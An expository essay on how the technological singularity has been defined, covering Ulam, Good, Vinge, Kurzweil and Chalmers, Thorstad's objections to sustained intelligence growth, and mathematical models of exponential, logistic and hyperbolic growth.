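# Defining the technological singularity: the problem of saying too little or describing nothing

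## Why the singularity is hard to define

The technological singularity is a supposed future event, or period, after which technology driven by greater-than-human intelligence transforms human affairs beyond recognition. Futurists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued about it for decades, and in 2026 several heads of technology companies announced that it had begun. Some of them mean a certain speed of technical change, others a machine more intelligent than any person, and others the point at which forecasting fails. Someone who accepts one of these ideas may have good reasons to reject the rest.

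Nobody can settle whether the singularity is near, or even possible, without defining it. Existing definitions tend to fail in one of two ways. Some are so broad that ordinary progress already meets them, and others refer to a future so unlike anything familiar that they don't convey what it would be like.

### Origins of the idea

The best-known early use of "singularity" for technological change comes from an obituary. In *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend and fellow mathematician about the accelerating progress of technology and the accompanying changes in human life, which gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". The sentence paraphrases one conversation in a 25-year friendship, and Ulam does not say which of the two men chose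 the word. Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, nevertheless presents most of the sentence as a quotation from von Neumann. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described his first draft of the obituary as "written in haste", though he expected to have time for changes.

Ulam's sentence is about the pace of technology and its effect on how people live, and it doesn't mention thinking machines. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving well, as 1/x does at zero. An essential singularity is a more extreme kind, near which a function of complex numbers comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. Ulam gave no function or formula, so the phrase is best read as a figure of speech, which could equally well describe a quantity that goes to infinity or a point where calculation fails. Transpolitica's *What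 is the Singularity?* cites a similar usage by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, for whom a singular point was a watershed where an imperceptible deviation decides the outcome and prediction becomes impossible.

The idea of an ultraintelligent machine came from the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines it as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) reproduces the passage with a condition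 that many quotations omit: the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's definition guarantees only part of this. A machine that beats people at every intellectual task also beats them at designing machines, and since people designed it, it can presumably improve on its own design. It is an open empirical question whether the improvement will be large, and whether the next machine will find a further one as easily. Good wrote "unquestionably" without answering either question. The philosopher David Chalmers later reconstructed the argument and stated its premises explicitly.

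Good had sketched the same process in a 1959 IBM lecture, quoted by Stafforini, in which he was fairly definite about what would follow. People would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and no longer need to work, and the result would be either a Utopia or the extermination of the human race. By 1965 he was more reticent. His paper of that year concludes, in a passage reprinted on organism.earth, that the explosion will transform society "in an unimaginable way". In the abstract, Good asked about the later machines, which other machines will design, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

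Good never used the word singularity, as Danaylov points out. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied it to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence in *Omni* magazine in 1983 and developed the idea in a 1993 essay. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, then brought the word to a mass audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). His definition rests on the pace of technological change, which was Ulam's subject, but his account also includes the machines Good described.

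### End state, process and mechanism

Much of the confusion comes from using "singularity" for both an outcome and the process that is supposed to lead to it. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, introduces "technological singularity" as a later name for what Good called the intelligence explosion. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, has admitted to the same conflation. In reply to a reader, he conceded that the older singularity was a phase transition and that the intelligence explosion was a supposed means of reaching it.

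*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes three terms more clearly. The singularity is the hypothesised end state, a world in which human affairs have changed beyond recognition. The intelligence explosion is the process that brings it about, in which intelligent systems design more intelligent ones until intelligence is far above the human level. Recursive self-improvement is the mechanism that drives this process, a loop in which an AI system's gains increase the capacity to make further gains.

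A system can improve itself recursively without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose that each improvement makes possible, on average, *r* more of the same size. Starting from one improvement, the total is 1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ and so on. If *r* is 0.5, the system never stops improving itself, but the total never reaches 2. If *r* is 1.1, the system explodes, and the fiftieth round alone brings about 117 improvements. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, also put the threshold at *r* = 1 when he compared the explosion to a nuclear chain reaction in which each improvement triggers, on average, more than one other. The evidence that Zhang and colleagues review suggests that most present-day loops in which a language model works on itself unaided fall below this threshold. For example, Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its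 own answers, levels off after a few rounds.

The end state could also arrive without an explosion. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg (2009) describes a "linear takeover" in which human intelligence stays at a constant level *X* while machine intelligence grows by the same amount each year, as *a* + *bt*. The two meet when *t* equals (*X* − *a*)/*b*, and from then on the machines are ahead, although nothing has accelerated. People would probably still experience this as a jump, because they are poor at distinguishing levels of intelligence below their own and would notice little until the machines drew close. Conversely, an explosion might reach some limit before it had changed much outside the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues' chain of end state, process and mechanism therefore describes one route to a singularity, the one Good described, but does not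 establish what the word must mean.

### How writers have sorted the meanings

Several authors have tried to put the competing meanings in order. Yudkowsky counted three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong one:

- *Accelerating change* (Kurzweil). Technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up. In the strong version it follows curves smooth enough for forecasters to date future inventions.
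- *Event horizon* (Vinge). Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, which will make the future different in kind from the past. In the strong version nobody less intelligent than the new minds can predict anything about it.
- *Intelligence explosion* (Good, and Yudkowsky himself). Minds that can improve minds close a feedback loop. In the strong version the loop runs rapidly up to superintelligence, meaning systems far above the best humans in the cognitive capacities that matter.

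Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing hardware, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. This forecast contradicts the strong event-horizon claim because it makes a prediction at all, and the strong explosion claim because it assumes that far better designers would not change the doubling time.

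Sandberg found nine meanings in the literature. Some don't require superintelligence, such as a crisis caused by growing complexity, or the inflexion point where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down. Another is infinite progress, where the rate of advance in some domain becomes infinite at a finite date, which Sandberg thought few people, if any, find plausible. He reduced the nine to three main groupings that nearly match Yudkowsky's, with "prediction horizon" in place of "event horizon", and credited the philosopher Nick Bostrom with noticing them in 1998. He also warned that many authors, including Vinge, mix meanings, and that some critics would abandon the term.

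In August 2025, Max More returned to the same three headings in "The Non-Singular Singularity", a post in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*. An exchange under the post shows why they should be kept apart. A reader objected that American productivity rose by 110 percent in the 35 years up to 1985 but by only 79 percent in the next 35, the reverse of what an approaching singularity should produce. More granted that recent decades give little support to a smooth exponential, and added that many enthusiasts expect a break in the trend instead. His reply is fair, but it means that figures which count against accelerating change don't count against a break in the trend. Anyone who calls both "the singularity" can therefore lose the argument about accelerating change and go on believing in the singularity.

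### Too little, or nothing

Listing the meanings of "singularity" does not show that any of them is a good definition. A definition can fail through triviality or ineffability, as two made-up examples show. If the singularity is the time when "machines become more capable than before", then the pocket calculator brought it about by outdoing the adding machine it replaced. Defining it instead as "an event of which nothing can be said" excludes the calculator but leaves nobody knowing what to look for.

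A definition is trivial if ordinary progress, such as the calculator, already satisfies it. Yudkowsky's core claim for accelerating change, that change today is faster than it was 500 years ago, would make a poor definition because, by his own account, it is already true. Sandberg's list includes "self improving technology", in which better technology allows faster development of new technology. Any workshop that uses its lathes to build better lathes fits that description.

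A definition can also make a claim true by wording alone. Danaylov quotes Bostrom's 1997 definition of a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. By this definition, "a superintelligence will outdo human scientists" is hardly a forecast, because it repeats what the word means. The forecast is that someone will build one, and the definition is no evidence for that.

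The remaining kind of triviality is emptiness, where a definition picks out a real moment but nothing interesting follows from it. An old FAQ by the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, defined the singularity as the time when technological development is fastest. Yudkowsky objected, asking what made that point interesting "apart from its definition" and what its consequences were. The wording also nearly guarantees that a singularity will occur, since anything that speeds up and later slows down has a fastest moment.

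Ineffability has two sources, one of which is a quantity too abstract to picture. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, follows an earlier collection of essays in dividing any singularity hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, a claim that the quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. The quantity is usually intelligence, and advocates speak of machines two or three orders of magnitude above the human level. A mind with a hundred times the intelligence is harder to imagine than a car that goes a hundred times as fast, because intelligence has no agreed unit and we can't infer the mind's behaviour from the number alone.

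The other source of difficulty is the unqualified claim that the future is beyond human understanding. Good's word "unimaginable" already suggests this, and Vinge wrote in 1983 that the world would pass "far beyond our understanding". Sceptics describe the singularity in the same way. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, by a computer scientist who doubts the idea, describes a moment when change is so rapid that "we have no hope of understanding its implications". Even Danaylov, an enthusiast, concluded after collecting his definitions that people use the term "to show (or hide) our own ignorance".

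The two failures are hard to avoid together because the usual fix for one leads to the other. An author who worries that calculators or faster chips will satisfy the definition makes it stricter, moving from "surpass" to "far surpass", then to several orders of magnitude, then to minds that people cannot comprehend. Each step removes something that a reader could picture or test. An author who wants a definition that people can picture ties it to something familiar, such as hardware speed or economic growth, and ordinary progress may then satisfy it again. This makes a definition that is both demanding and clear difficult to write, but not logically impossible.

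No single author seems to have stated both failures, saying too little and describing nothing, together under one name. The dilemma combines Yudkowsky's objection to definitions from which nothing follows with Danaylov's objection to the ignorance behind the word. Thorstad comes closest to joining them. In response to the claim that the intelligence of artificial agents grew by a factor of thirty-three million in fifty years, he asks for a notion of intelligence on which such claims can be "both true and able to do the work" that advocates need from them. A measure that makes the figure true may be too weak to support talk of a break in history, while one strong enough to support it may make the figure false or impossible to interpret.

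### Four tests for a definition

The following questions are a working tool for comparing definitions. No author in this literature proposed them, but each is based on a complaint described above.

1. Does the definition exclude ordinary progress? A calculator, or a good decade for chip design, should not be enough.
2. Can anyone check it? Some possible observation must count for or against the event's having happened.
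3. Does anything follow about the world afterwards? A reader should learn something about work, power or knowledge that the definition does not merely repeat.
4. Does it leave open whether the event will happen? Believers and sceptics should be able to disagree about one and the same thing.

"Machines become more capable than before" passes only the second test. "An event of which nothing can be said" passes the first because it excludes things like a calculator, about which people can say plenty. It may also pass the fourth, but it fails the second and third. The idea of infinite progress fails less obviously. It excludes ordinary progress, but no instrument could record an infinite rate. If progress is measured by stored information, the physical limits that Sandberg cites rule out an infinite amount, so the definition almost settles the question in the sceptic's favour.

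Ulam's sentence is harder to judge because it depends on the phrase "as we know them". Factories and railways ended human affairs as a medieval farmer knew them, so on a loose reading the singularity happened a century or two ago. Ulam did not say how much stricter a reading he intended. Good's machine is easier to judge, at least on the first test, because no calculator surpasses people at every intellectual activity.

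## Defining it by a rise in cognitive capacity

Good defined the ultraintelligent machine, but he never defined the "intelligence explosion" he expected it to cause. Many later writers define the singularity as that explosion, meaning a rise in some cognitive capacity (any ability to do mental work) in which each machine designs a more capable one. A useful definition of this kind has to state how large the rise must be and what it would change in the rest of the world.

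### The gaps in Good's argument

Good's 1965 argument depends on the claim that an ultraintelligent machine could improve on itself because it would be a better designer than the people who made it. But Good compares the machine with individuals ("any man however clever"), whereas a large community of engineers would probably design it, drawing on decades of earlier work. The machine could be a better designer than each of them and still be unable to improve on what they achieved together. An advocate could fix this by comparing the machine with the best research organisation instead of the best researcher, though that standard is harder to meet.

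Even if machines can improve on themselves, intelligence explodes only if they actually do so and the improvements don't dwindle.

Surpassing people matters less to the argument than the definition suggests. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, asked only for a machine "good enough" to start designing a better one. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, points out that even a system far below the human level would start the process if it could design significantly better systems, although he thinks it unclear whether any such system is possible. The argument depends on skill at designing machines, not on superiority at law or medicine. Broader superiority matters to what happens afterwards, because a machine that surpasses people at everything could take over anyone's mental work. A machine that excelled only at designing machines that design machines might be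 useless for any other purpose.

In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers recalls a parody of Good's argument suggested by a teacher in a Berkeley audience. A "superteacher" is someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is part of teaching, a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would believe this. Chalmers observes that we may have no way to train a superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10% better than another doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. Designing AI may well be different from teaching, but we need facts about AI to show that, because Good's wording fits both cases.

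### Chalmers's AI, AI+ and AI++

Chalmers noticed that people use "singularity" in a loose sense, for ever faster technological change with unpredictable results, and in a strict sense, for a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. He adopted a moderate sense, an intelligence explosion through Good's recursive mechanism, whether or not anything becomes infinite. A speed explosion, in which faster machines design faster machines, may accompany it but is a separate idea.

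To state the argument he introduced three terms:

- *AI* is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human.
- *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- *AI++*, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Three premises connect them. The equivalence premise is that people will build AI before long, the extension premise is that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and the amplification premise is that AI++ will follow soon after AI+. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, which he considers conservative.

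Chalmers defends the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so intelligent designers should manage it faster. The extension premise depends on how people build the first AI. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but improving the method doesn't produce more intelligent children. Likewise, emulating a brain more accurately doesn't make the emulation more intelligent than the brain. But software and learning algorithms can nearly always be improved, so he expects an AI built with them to lead to AI+. His case for amplification is essentially Good's argument.

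For this argument, Chalmers measures intelligence entirely by behaviour. A system with superintelligent outputs would count as superintelligent even if it had no consciousness, because it would transform the world just as much. This makes it easier to check whether a system meets the definition, since an observer needs to look only at what the system does.

Every premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational. People or machines might lose interest in building successors or prevent others from doing so. Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely.

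He was careful not to define a defeater as anything that would prevent a singularity, because his conclusion would then be the nearly trivial claim that there will be a singularity unless something prevents it. But he conceded in a footnote that the boundary is blurry, since when a machine fails to build a better one for lack of resources, we could say either that circumstances prevented it or that it never had the capacity. If every shortage of energy, chips or money counts as a defeater, his conclusion could be consistent with almost any failure of AI to improve.

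The mouse comparison improves on Good's "far surpass" because it replaces an adverb with a familiar gap. It still requires a single scale for mice, people and machines, with a definite distance between mouse and human. It also gives no indication of what AI++ would have that humans lack, in the way that mice lack language and science.

### How much better each machine must be

Suppose that each machine is 10% more capable than its designer. Since the gains compound, 50 generations multiply capacity by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. Now suppose instead that the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Capacity then never exceeds about 1.21 times its starting level. Chalmers mentions this pattern of halving gains as one way his argument could fail.

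In one intermediate case, the gain in each generation is 10% divided by the generation's number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on). Capacity then eventually passes any limit, but extremely slowly. The table shows capacity as a multiple of its starting level.

| Generation | Constant gains of 10% | 10% divided by generation number | Halving gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
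| 10 | 2.59 | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.56 | 1.21 |
| Upper limit | none | none | about 1.21 |

In every column, each machine designs a better one. But when each gain is half the previous one, the total improvement over infinitely many generations is no more than an ordinary software upgrade might achieve. A definition that requires only a rise in every generation is therefore trivial. Requiring capacity to pass every limit eventually doesn't help much either. The middle column does so, but takes about 60 billion billion generations to reach a hundredfold rise, which is nearly two trillion years at one generation per second. The definition must require a large rise within a stated time.

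The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit, as in the column for halving gains. Chalmers answered that he had already ruled this out by setting a minimum step, δ, equal to the first AI+'s improvement over its creator. A later machine belongs to the series only if it improves on its own designer by at least δ. If δ is 10%, the halving series stops after one generation, because the next gain is only 5%. This reply is logically correct, but it only settles which machines belong to the series. It leaves open whether anyone, human or machine, can keep making improvements of that size.

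The economist Robin Hanson complained that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be significant. Average IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect, and culture develops as well. Hanson argued that these processes, left alone for long enough, would lead to AI++ anyway. Chalmers replied by pointing to his time limits, without which Hanson's charge of triviality would have been right. At three points a decade, scores would rise by 90 points in 300 years, which might raise people to the level of AI+ but nowhere near AI++.

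Chalmers's reply also contains a better definition than his original paper. In the reply, he describes a singularity as "a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence" that happens because each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones. This specifies the size of the rise and, roughly, its pace. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012) similarly defines an intelligence explosion as rapidly increasing intelligence far beyond the human level, and reserves the term "intelligence singularity" for infinite intelligence in finite time.

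Requiring a rise of a certain size still means little without a scale. Suppose the first designer scores 100 and each machine scores 10% more than the last, so that the fiftieth machine scores about 11,740. If we replace every score with its base-10 logarithm, the 117-fold rise becomes roughly a doubling, from 2 to about 4.07, though the machines are the same. Rescaling can also make a bounded rise unbounded. In the halving series, the distance between a machine's capacity and the upper limit shrinks by roughly half each generation. If we define a new score as 1 divided by that distance, the score nearly doubles each generation and grows without limit.

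Chalmers acknowledges that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure. He therefore allows only measures that agree well enough with our intuitions about intelligence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. Chalmers replied that a human-centred measure would at least capture something humans care about.

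That is a reasonable but limited answer, and it explains why some measures are useless here. Selmer Bringsjord, another commentator, ranked minds by the class of problems they can compute and argued that no machine can build another in a higher class. Chalmers pointed out that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein could all belong to the same class, so the ranking doesn't capture the differences that matter. But intuition is more useful for ruling out bad scales than for choosing between reasonable ones. Most people can tell that Einstein was more intelligent than a mouse, but few would have any idea whether he was ten times or ten thousand times as intelligent.

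### The proportionality thesis

Whether AI would follow the column of constant gains or one of the others is an empirical question. Chalmers's own answer, which he calls a proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His argument needs this to hold for only one type of machine, and only for as many steps as it takes to reach superintelligence. If superintelligence means a hundredfold rise, 49 steps of 10% are enough.

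His direct evidence for the thesis is brief. He argues that small differences in design ability seem to lead to large differences in what people design. His example is that the difference between Alan Turing and an average human led to the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance".

Thorstad finds two faults with this example. It comes from a single moment at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Sceptics can accept that gains were proportionate then and still deny that they will remain so through a long series of self-improvements. The example also confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but much less able to design a computer. Restricting the example to design ability doesn't fix it, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines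 could design anything, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small.

The confusion affects the definition as well as the evidence. A rise in intelligence is a different event from a rise in the ability to design intelligent systems, but Good switches between the two in his argument without saying so.

Thorstad also gives reasons to expect shrinking gains. The most important is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, each billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. The productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014.

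These figures show that the problems became harder. Human researchers did not become many times more capable in those decades, so the figures don't show that gains must shrink when the researchers themselves improve. Thorstad replies that the difficulty lies in the problem and that a new kind of researcher can't remove it. This is true, but the proportionality thesis requires only that the designers' ability grow at least as fast as the difficulty of the next improvement. Chips kept getting better on schedule despite the eighteen-fold fall in productivity because companies added more money and people. Thorstad thinks they can't do this indefinitely, and he may be right. It remains disputed whether better AI researchers could make up the difference.

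Bottlenecks are harder to dismiss. If machines can speed up nine-tenths of a procedure's steps without limit, but not the remaining tenth, the whole procedure becomes at most ten times as fast. Thorstad expects such bottlenecks in mining, building factories and generating electricity. There are physical constraints too. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so engineers can't go on shrinking them for long.

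Some of these objections are compatible with Chalmers's argument. He lists limited resources among the situational defeaters, so he could accept that a shortage of power plants would stop the explosion and still maintain that it would happen absent defeaters. He himself expects energy to last for many generations of AI+. Thorstad disputes the claim that an explosion will actually happen. A definition of the singularity that borrows "absent defeaters" from Chalmers's argument risks being one that no actual shortage could count against.

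Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible" in his 2022 working paper, but "undersupported" in the abstract of the published article. The milder word fits his evidence better, because he shows that advocates have assumed sustained growth without proving it, not that it can't happen. Chalmers would partly agree. In 2012 he was disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, because he suspected that his argument's success might depend largely on it.

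### An explosion without intelligence

Some researchers deny that intelligence is a single thing that a machine could have more or less of. Chalmers therefore devised a second version of his argument that replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more G are proportionately better at creating systems with more of it. H is a capacity we care about that rises when G rises enough. If people can create a system with more G than they have, both G and H will explode unless something prevents it.

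In the original argument, G and H were both intelligence. Chalmers suggests that G could instead be programming ability, and H some specific kind of reasoning. Good programmers can write programs that program better than they do, and those programs can write better ones. Skill at reasoning may improve along the way.

He also gives a formal version. Let *G*(*x*) be a positive number that measures how much of the capacity a system *x* has, and let *G*′(*x*) be the highest value of *G* among all the systems that *x* is able to create. Starting from human designers, *G* is self-amplifying under two conditions. People must be able to create a system with more of the capacity than they have themselves. And for any systems *a* and *b* in the line that they start, if *G*(*a*) is greater than *G*(*b*), then

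*G*′(*a*) / *G*′(*b*) ≥ *G*(*a*) / *G*(*b*).

The inequality means that if one system has twice as much *G* as another, it can create systems with at least twice as much *G* as the other can. Suppose the first machine has δ times as much *G* as its human designers, where δ is greater than 1. By the inequality, it can create another machine with at least δ times its own *G*. After *n* generations, *G* is at least δⁿ times the human level. The column of constant gains in the table shows the case where δ is 1.1. The inequality is the proportionality thesis with *G* in place of intelligence, so Thorstad's doubts about shrinking gains apply equally to it.

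The connection between G and H is much weaker. Chalmers requires only that for any level of H, some level of G is enough to guarantee it. Suppose that H is the base-10 logarithm of G. This meets his condition, because H eventually passes every level, but each additional point of H takes a tenfold rise in G, or about 24 generations at gains of 10% per generation. G grows exponentially while H rises at a steady pace, so the capacity that people care about might improve no faster than it does today.

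Thorstad cites a survey that found a similar pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The computing power that people used grew exponentially, while performance improved only linearly. This isn't a direct test of Chalmers's premise, because computing power is not a self-amplifying cognitive capacity. The result also depends on the scale used to measure performance. Elo ratings, the usual measure of strength at chess and Go, are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so linear progress in rating is exponential progress in odds.

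### Why H needs a name

*The singularity overview and framework* (2012) calls the debate about whether general intelligence exists a red herring, because Chalmers's argument needs only some self-amplifying capacity that correlates with others of practical importance. This is a reasonable defence of the argument, but as a definition of the singularity it omits the important information about which capacities those are.

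Chalmers's definition counts very different futures as the same event. Suppose that programming ability explodes and the only other ability to rise with it is skill at chess. Both of his conditions hold, provided that somebody cares about chess, but human affairs go on much as before. If H is instead the ability to design weapons, the same formula describes a possible catastrophe. If H is the ability to do science, we might expect new medicines and materials faster than any human laboratory could produce them.

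Chalmers's examples of capacities that people care about include doing science, creating weapons, taking over the world, bringing about world peace and being happy. He thinks science would more plausibly rise with a self-amplifying capacity than happiness would. He also notes that H need not rise in the designing machines, as long as they become better at creating other systems that have it. A brilliant but miserable designer could still build happy machines. This makes an explosion of happiness easier to imagine, but the designer would also have to want to build such machines.

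Hutter mostly agrees with Chalmers's analysis but makes a related criticism, that it "cleverly circumvents" a proper definition of intelligence and so can't show what a society of ultra-intelligent beings would look like. He also asks whether outside observers would recognise an explosion at all. Chalmers wanted an argument that an explosion might happen, and leaving out the definition lets him make it without relying on a disputed concept. The omission is a fault only when someone treats his conclusion as a description of the future.

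The most ambitious choice for H is power over the physical world, where the link with intelligence is especially uncertain. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) separates intelligence from knowledge and from control, meaning the actions that a system is able and allowed to take. It models research as a search through hypotheses, of which a fraction *r* are productive. An agent of intelligence *β* picks the best hypothesis with probability *β* and otherwise picks at random, so its chance of a productive choice is *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, a perfect chooser (*β* = 1) succeeds every time and an ordinary one (*β* = 0.1) succeeds 19% of the time, so the perfect chooser is only about five times as fast. Its advantage can't exceed tenfold, however rare productive hypotheses become. In Luuk's simulations,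 even a perfect chooser took 902 units of time when each test was slow, as in a laboratory, but only 9.4 when tests were a hundred times faster, as in software.

Luuk's model shows how G could rise sharply while change in the world stays slow, but it doesn't show that this will happen. In the model, intelligence affects only the choice of what to test. An agent that invented a quicker test, or replaced most laboratory work with simulation, would exceed the model's ceiling, and clever researchers do invent quicker tests. Luuk accepts that the limits are weaker in purely digital work.

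Turning Chalmers's scheme into a definition requires filling in both blanks and setting a size and a time limit. For example, the singularity could be a period of a few decades in which AI systems' ability to design AI systems, and with it their ability to do scientific research, rises to a hundred times that of the best human research organisation. This definition excludes calculators and good years for chip design. Such a rise would also affect the world, since science would no longer depend on human scientists, and sceptics can deny that it will happen. But the definition is hard to apply, because nobody knows how to tell when research ability is a hundred times greater.

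If cognitive capacity is measured by results, greater speed or more copies can raise it as much as greater intelligence can. In 2010 Chalmers stipulated that speed alone does not make a system more intelligent. Two years later he imagined a being that could do in one second what took the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses five years, and judged it at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. Copies raise the same difficulty. A commenter in a forum thread on *Rebooting the singularity* asked whether running five instances of ChatGPT on a research project would make the final ideas five times as good. Research ability might rise fivefold if measured by the number of ideas, but not at all if measured by the quality of the best one.

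## Defining it by the shape of a growth curve

Some writers define the singularity by the shape of a growth curve because computing speed, economic output and population can be measured, while nobody has a unit for research ability. They pick a quantity, look at how it has grown, and place the singularity where the curve becomes infinite or extremely steep. Anyone with the figures can then check whether the curve fits.

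This approach is also closest to the mathematical meaning of "singularity". The function 1/*x*, which is undefined at zero, equals 10 when *x* is 0.1 and 1,000 when *x* is 0.001. If *x* is the time left before some date, the function describes a quantity that grows past any limit as the date approaches. Most kinds of growth, even very fast ones, never lead to such a date.

### Three kinds of growth

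Suppose that a quantity *y* starts at 1 and that *r*, which sets the pace of growth, is 0.1 per year.

- In *exponential growth*, the increase is proportional to the quantity itself. The equation is d*y*/d*t* = *ry*, with the solution *y* = eʳᵗ. The quantity always takes the same time to double, in this case 6.9 years.
- In *logistic growth*, the increase shrinks as the quantity nears a ceiling *K*. The equation is d*y*/d*t* = *ry*(1 − *y*/*K*), with the solution *y* = *K*/(1 + (*K* − 1)e⁻ʳᵗ). The curve has the shape of a flattened S.
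- In *hyperbolic growth*, the increase is proportional to the square of the quantity. The equation is d*y*/d*t* = *ry*², with the solution *y* = 1/(1 − *rt*). The doublings take 5 years, 2.5 years, 1.25 years and so on. These times add up to 10 years, at which point *y* is infinite.

The table gives the results, with a ceiling of 10 for the logistic curve.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
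|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.55 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 2.15 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 2.32 | infinite |
| 50 | 148 | 9.43 | no meaningful value |

At year five, the exponential and logistic curves are only about 6% apart, so a modest measurement error would hide the difference. If the ceiling were 1,000 instead of 10, the two would agree to two decimal places. Early figures are therefore almost no help in determining where a ceiling lies, or whether there is one.

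Hyperbolic growth is easier to recognise. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) recommends plotting the reciprocal, 1/*y*, against time. This turns a hyperbola into a straight line that falls to zero on the date of the singularity. In the example, the reciprocal is 1 at the start, 0.5 at year five and 0.1 at year nine. The reciprocal of an exponential curve flattens out and never reaches zero.

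Another advantage of defining a singularity by hyperbolic growth is that people who can't agree on how much growth would count as one can still roughly agree on when it would happen. Suppose one person thinks life becomes unrecognisable when *y* reaches 10, and another thinks it does at 1,000. The exponential curve reaches these levels 46 years apart, but the hyperbola reaches them at year 9 and year 9.99, less than a year apart.

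### The speed explosion

Growth tends to be hyperbolic when the thing growing also does the work that makes it grow. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, modelled such a case in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave a short version in 1996. Suppose that designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. As long as the designers are human, speed doubles every two years, which is exponential growth. Now suppose that AI systems running on those computers take over the work. Their first doubling takes two years, but afterwards they think twice as fast and do the next two years' work in one. The doubling after that takes six months, and the one after that takes three months. Since 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on adds up to 4, speed passes any finite limit within four years.

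The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption behind it can't hold for long, because the twenty-first generation of computers would have to be designed, built and running within about a minute. If a factory needs a month to produce each generation, however fast the designers think, speed can double at most once a month. Growth then becomes exponential again, so speed never becomes infinite, although it could still rise about 4,000-fold every year.

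Ihor Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, applies the same idea to intelligence. While people design AI, its level *A* grows at a rate set by their fixed intelligence *I*, so d*A*/d*t* = *kIA* and growth is exponential. When *A* reaches *I*, AI takes over the designing and *A* replaces *I* in the equation, so d*A*/d*t* = *kA*² and growth is hyperbolic.

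To illustrate the model, Kendiukhov uses processor performance as a rough measure of AI. He assumes that this performance doubles every 18 months and that human intelligence is a hundred times the present level of AI. In the model, machines then match human intelligence after about 10 years, and their intelligence becomes infinite 2.2 years later. If human intelligence were a thousand times the present level of AI, the singularity would come only five years later.

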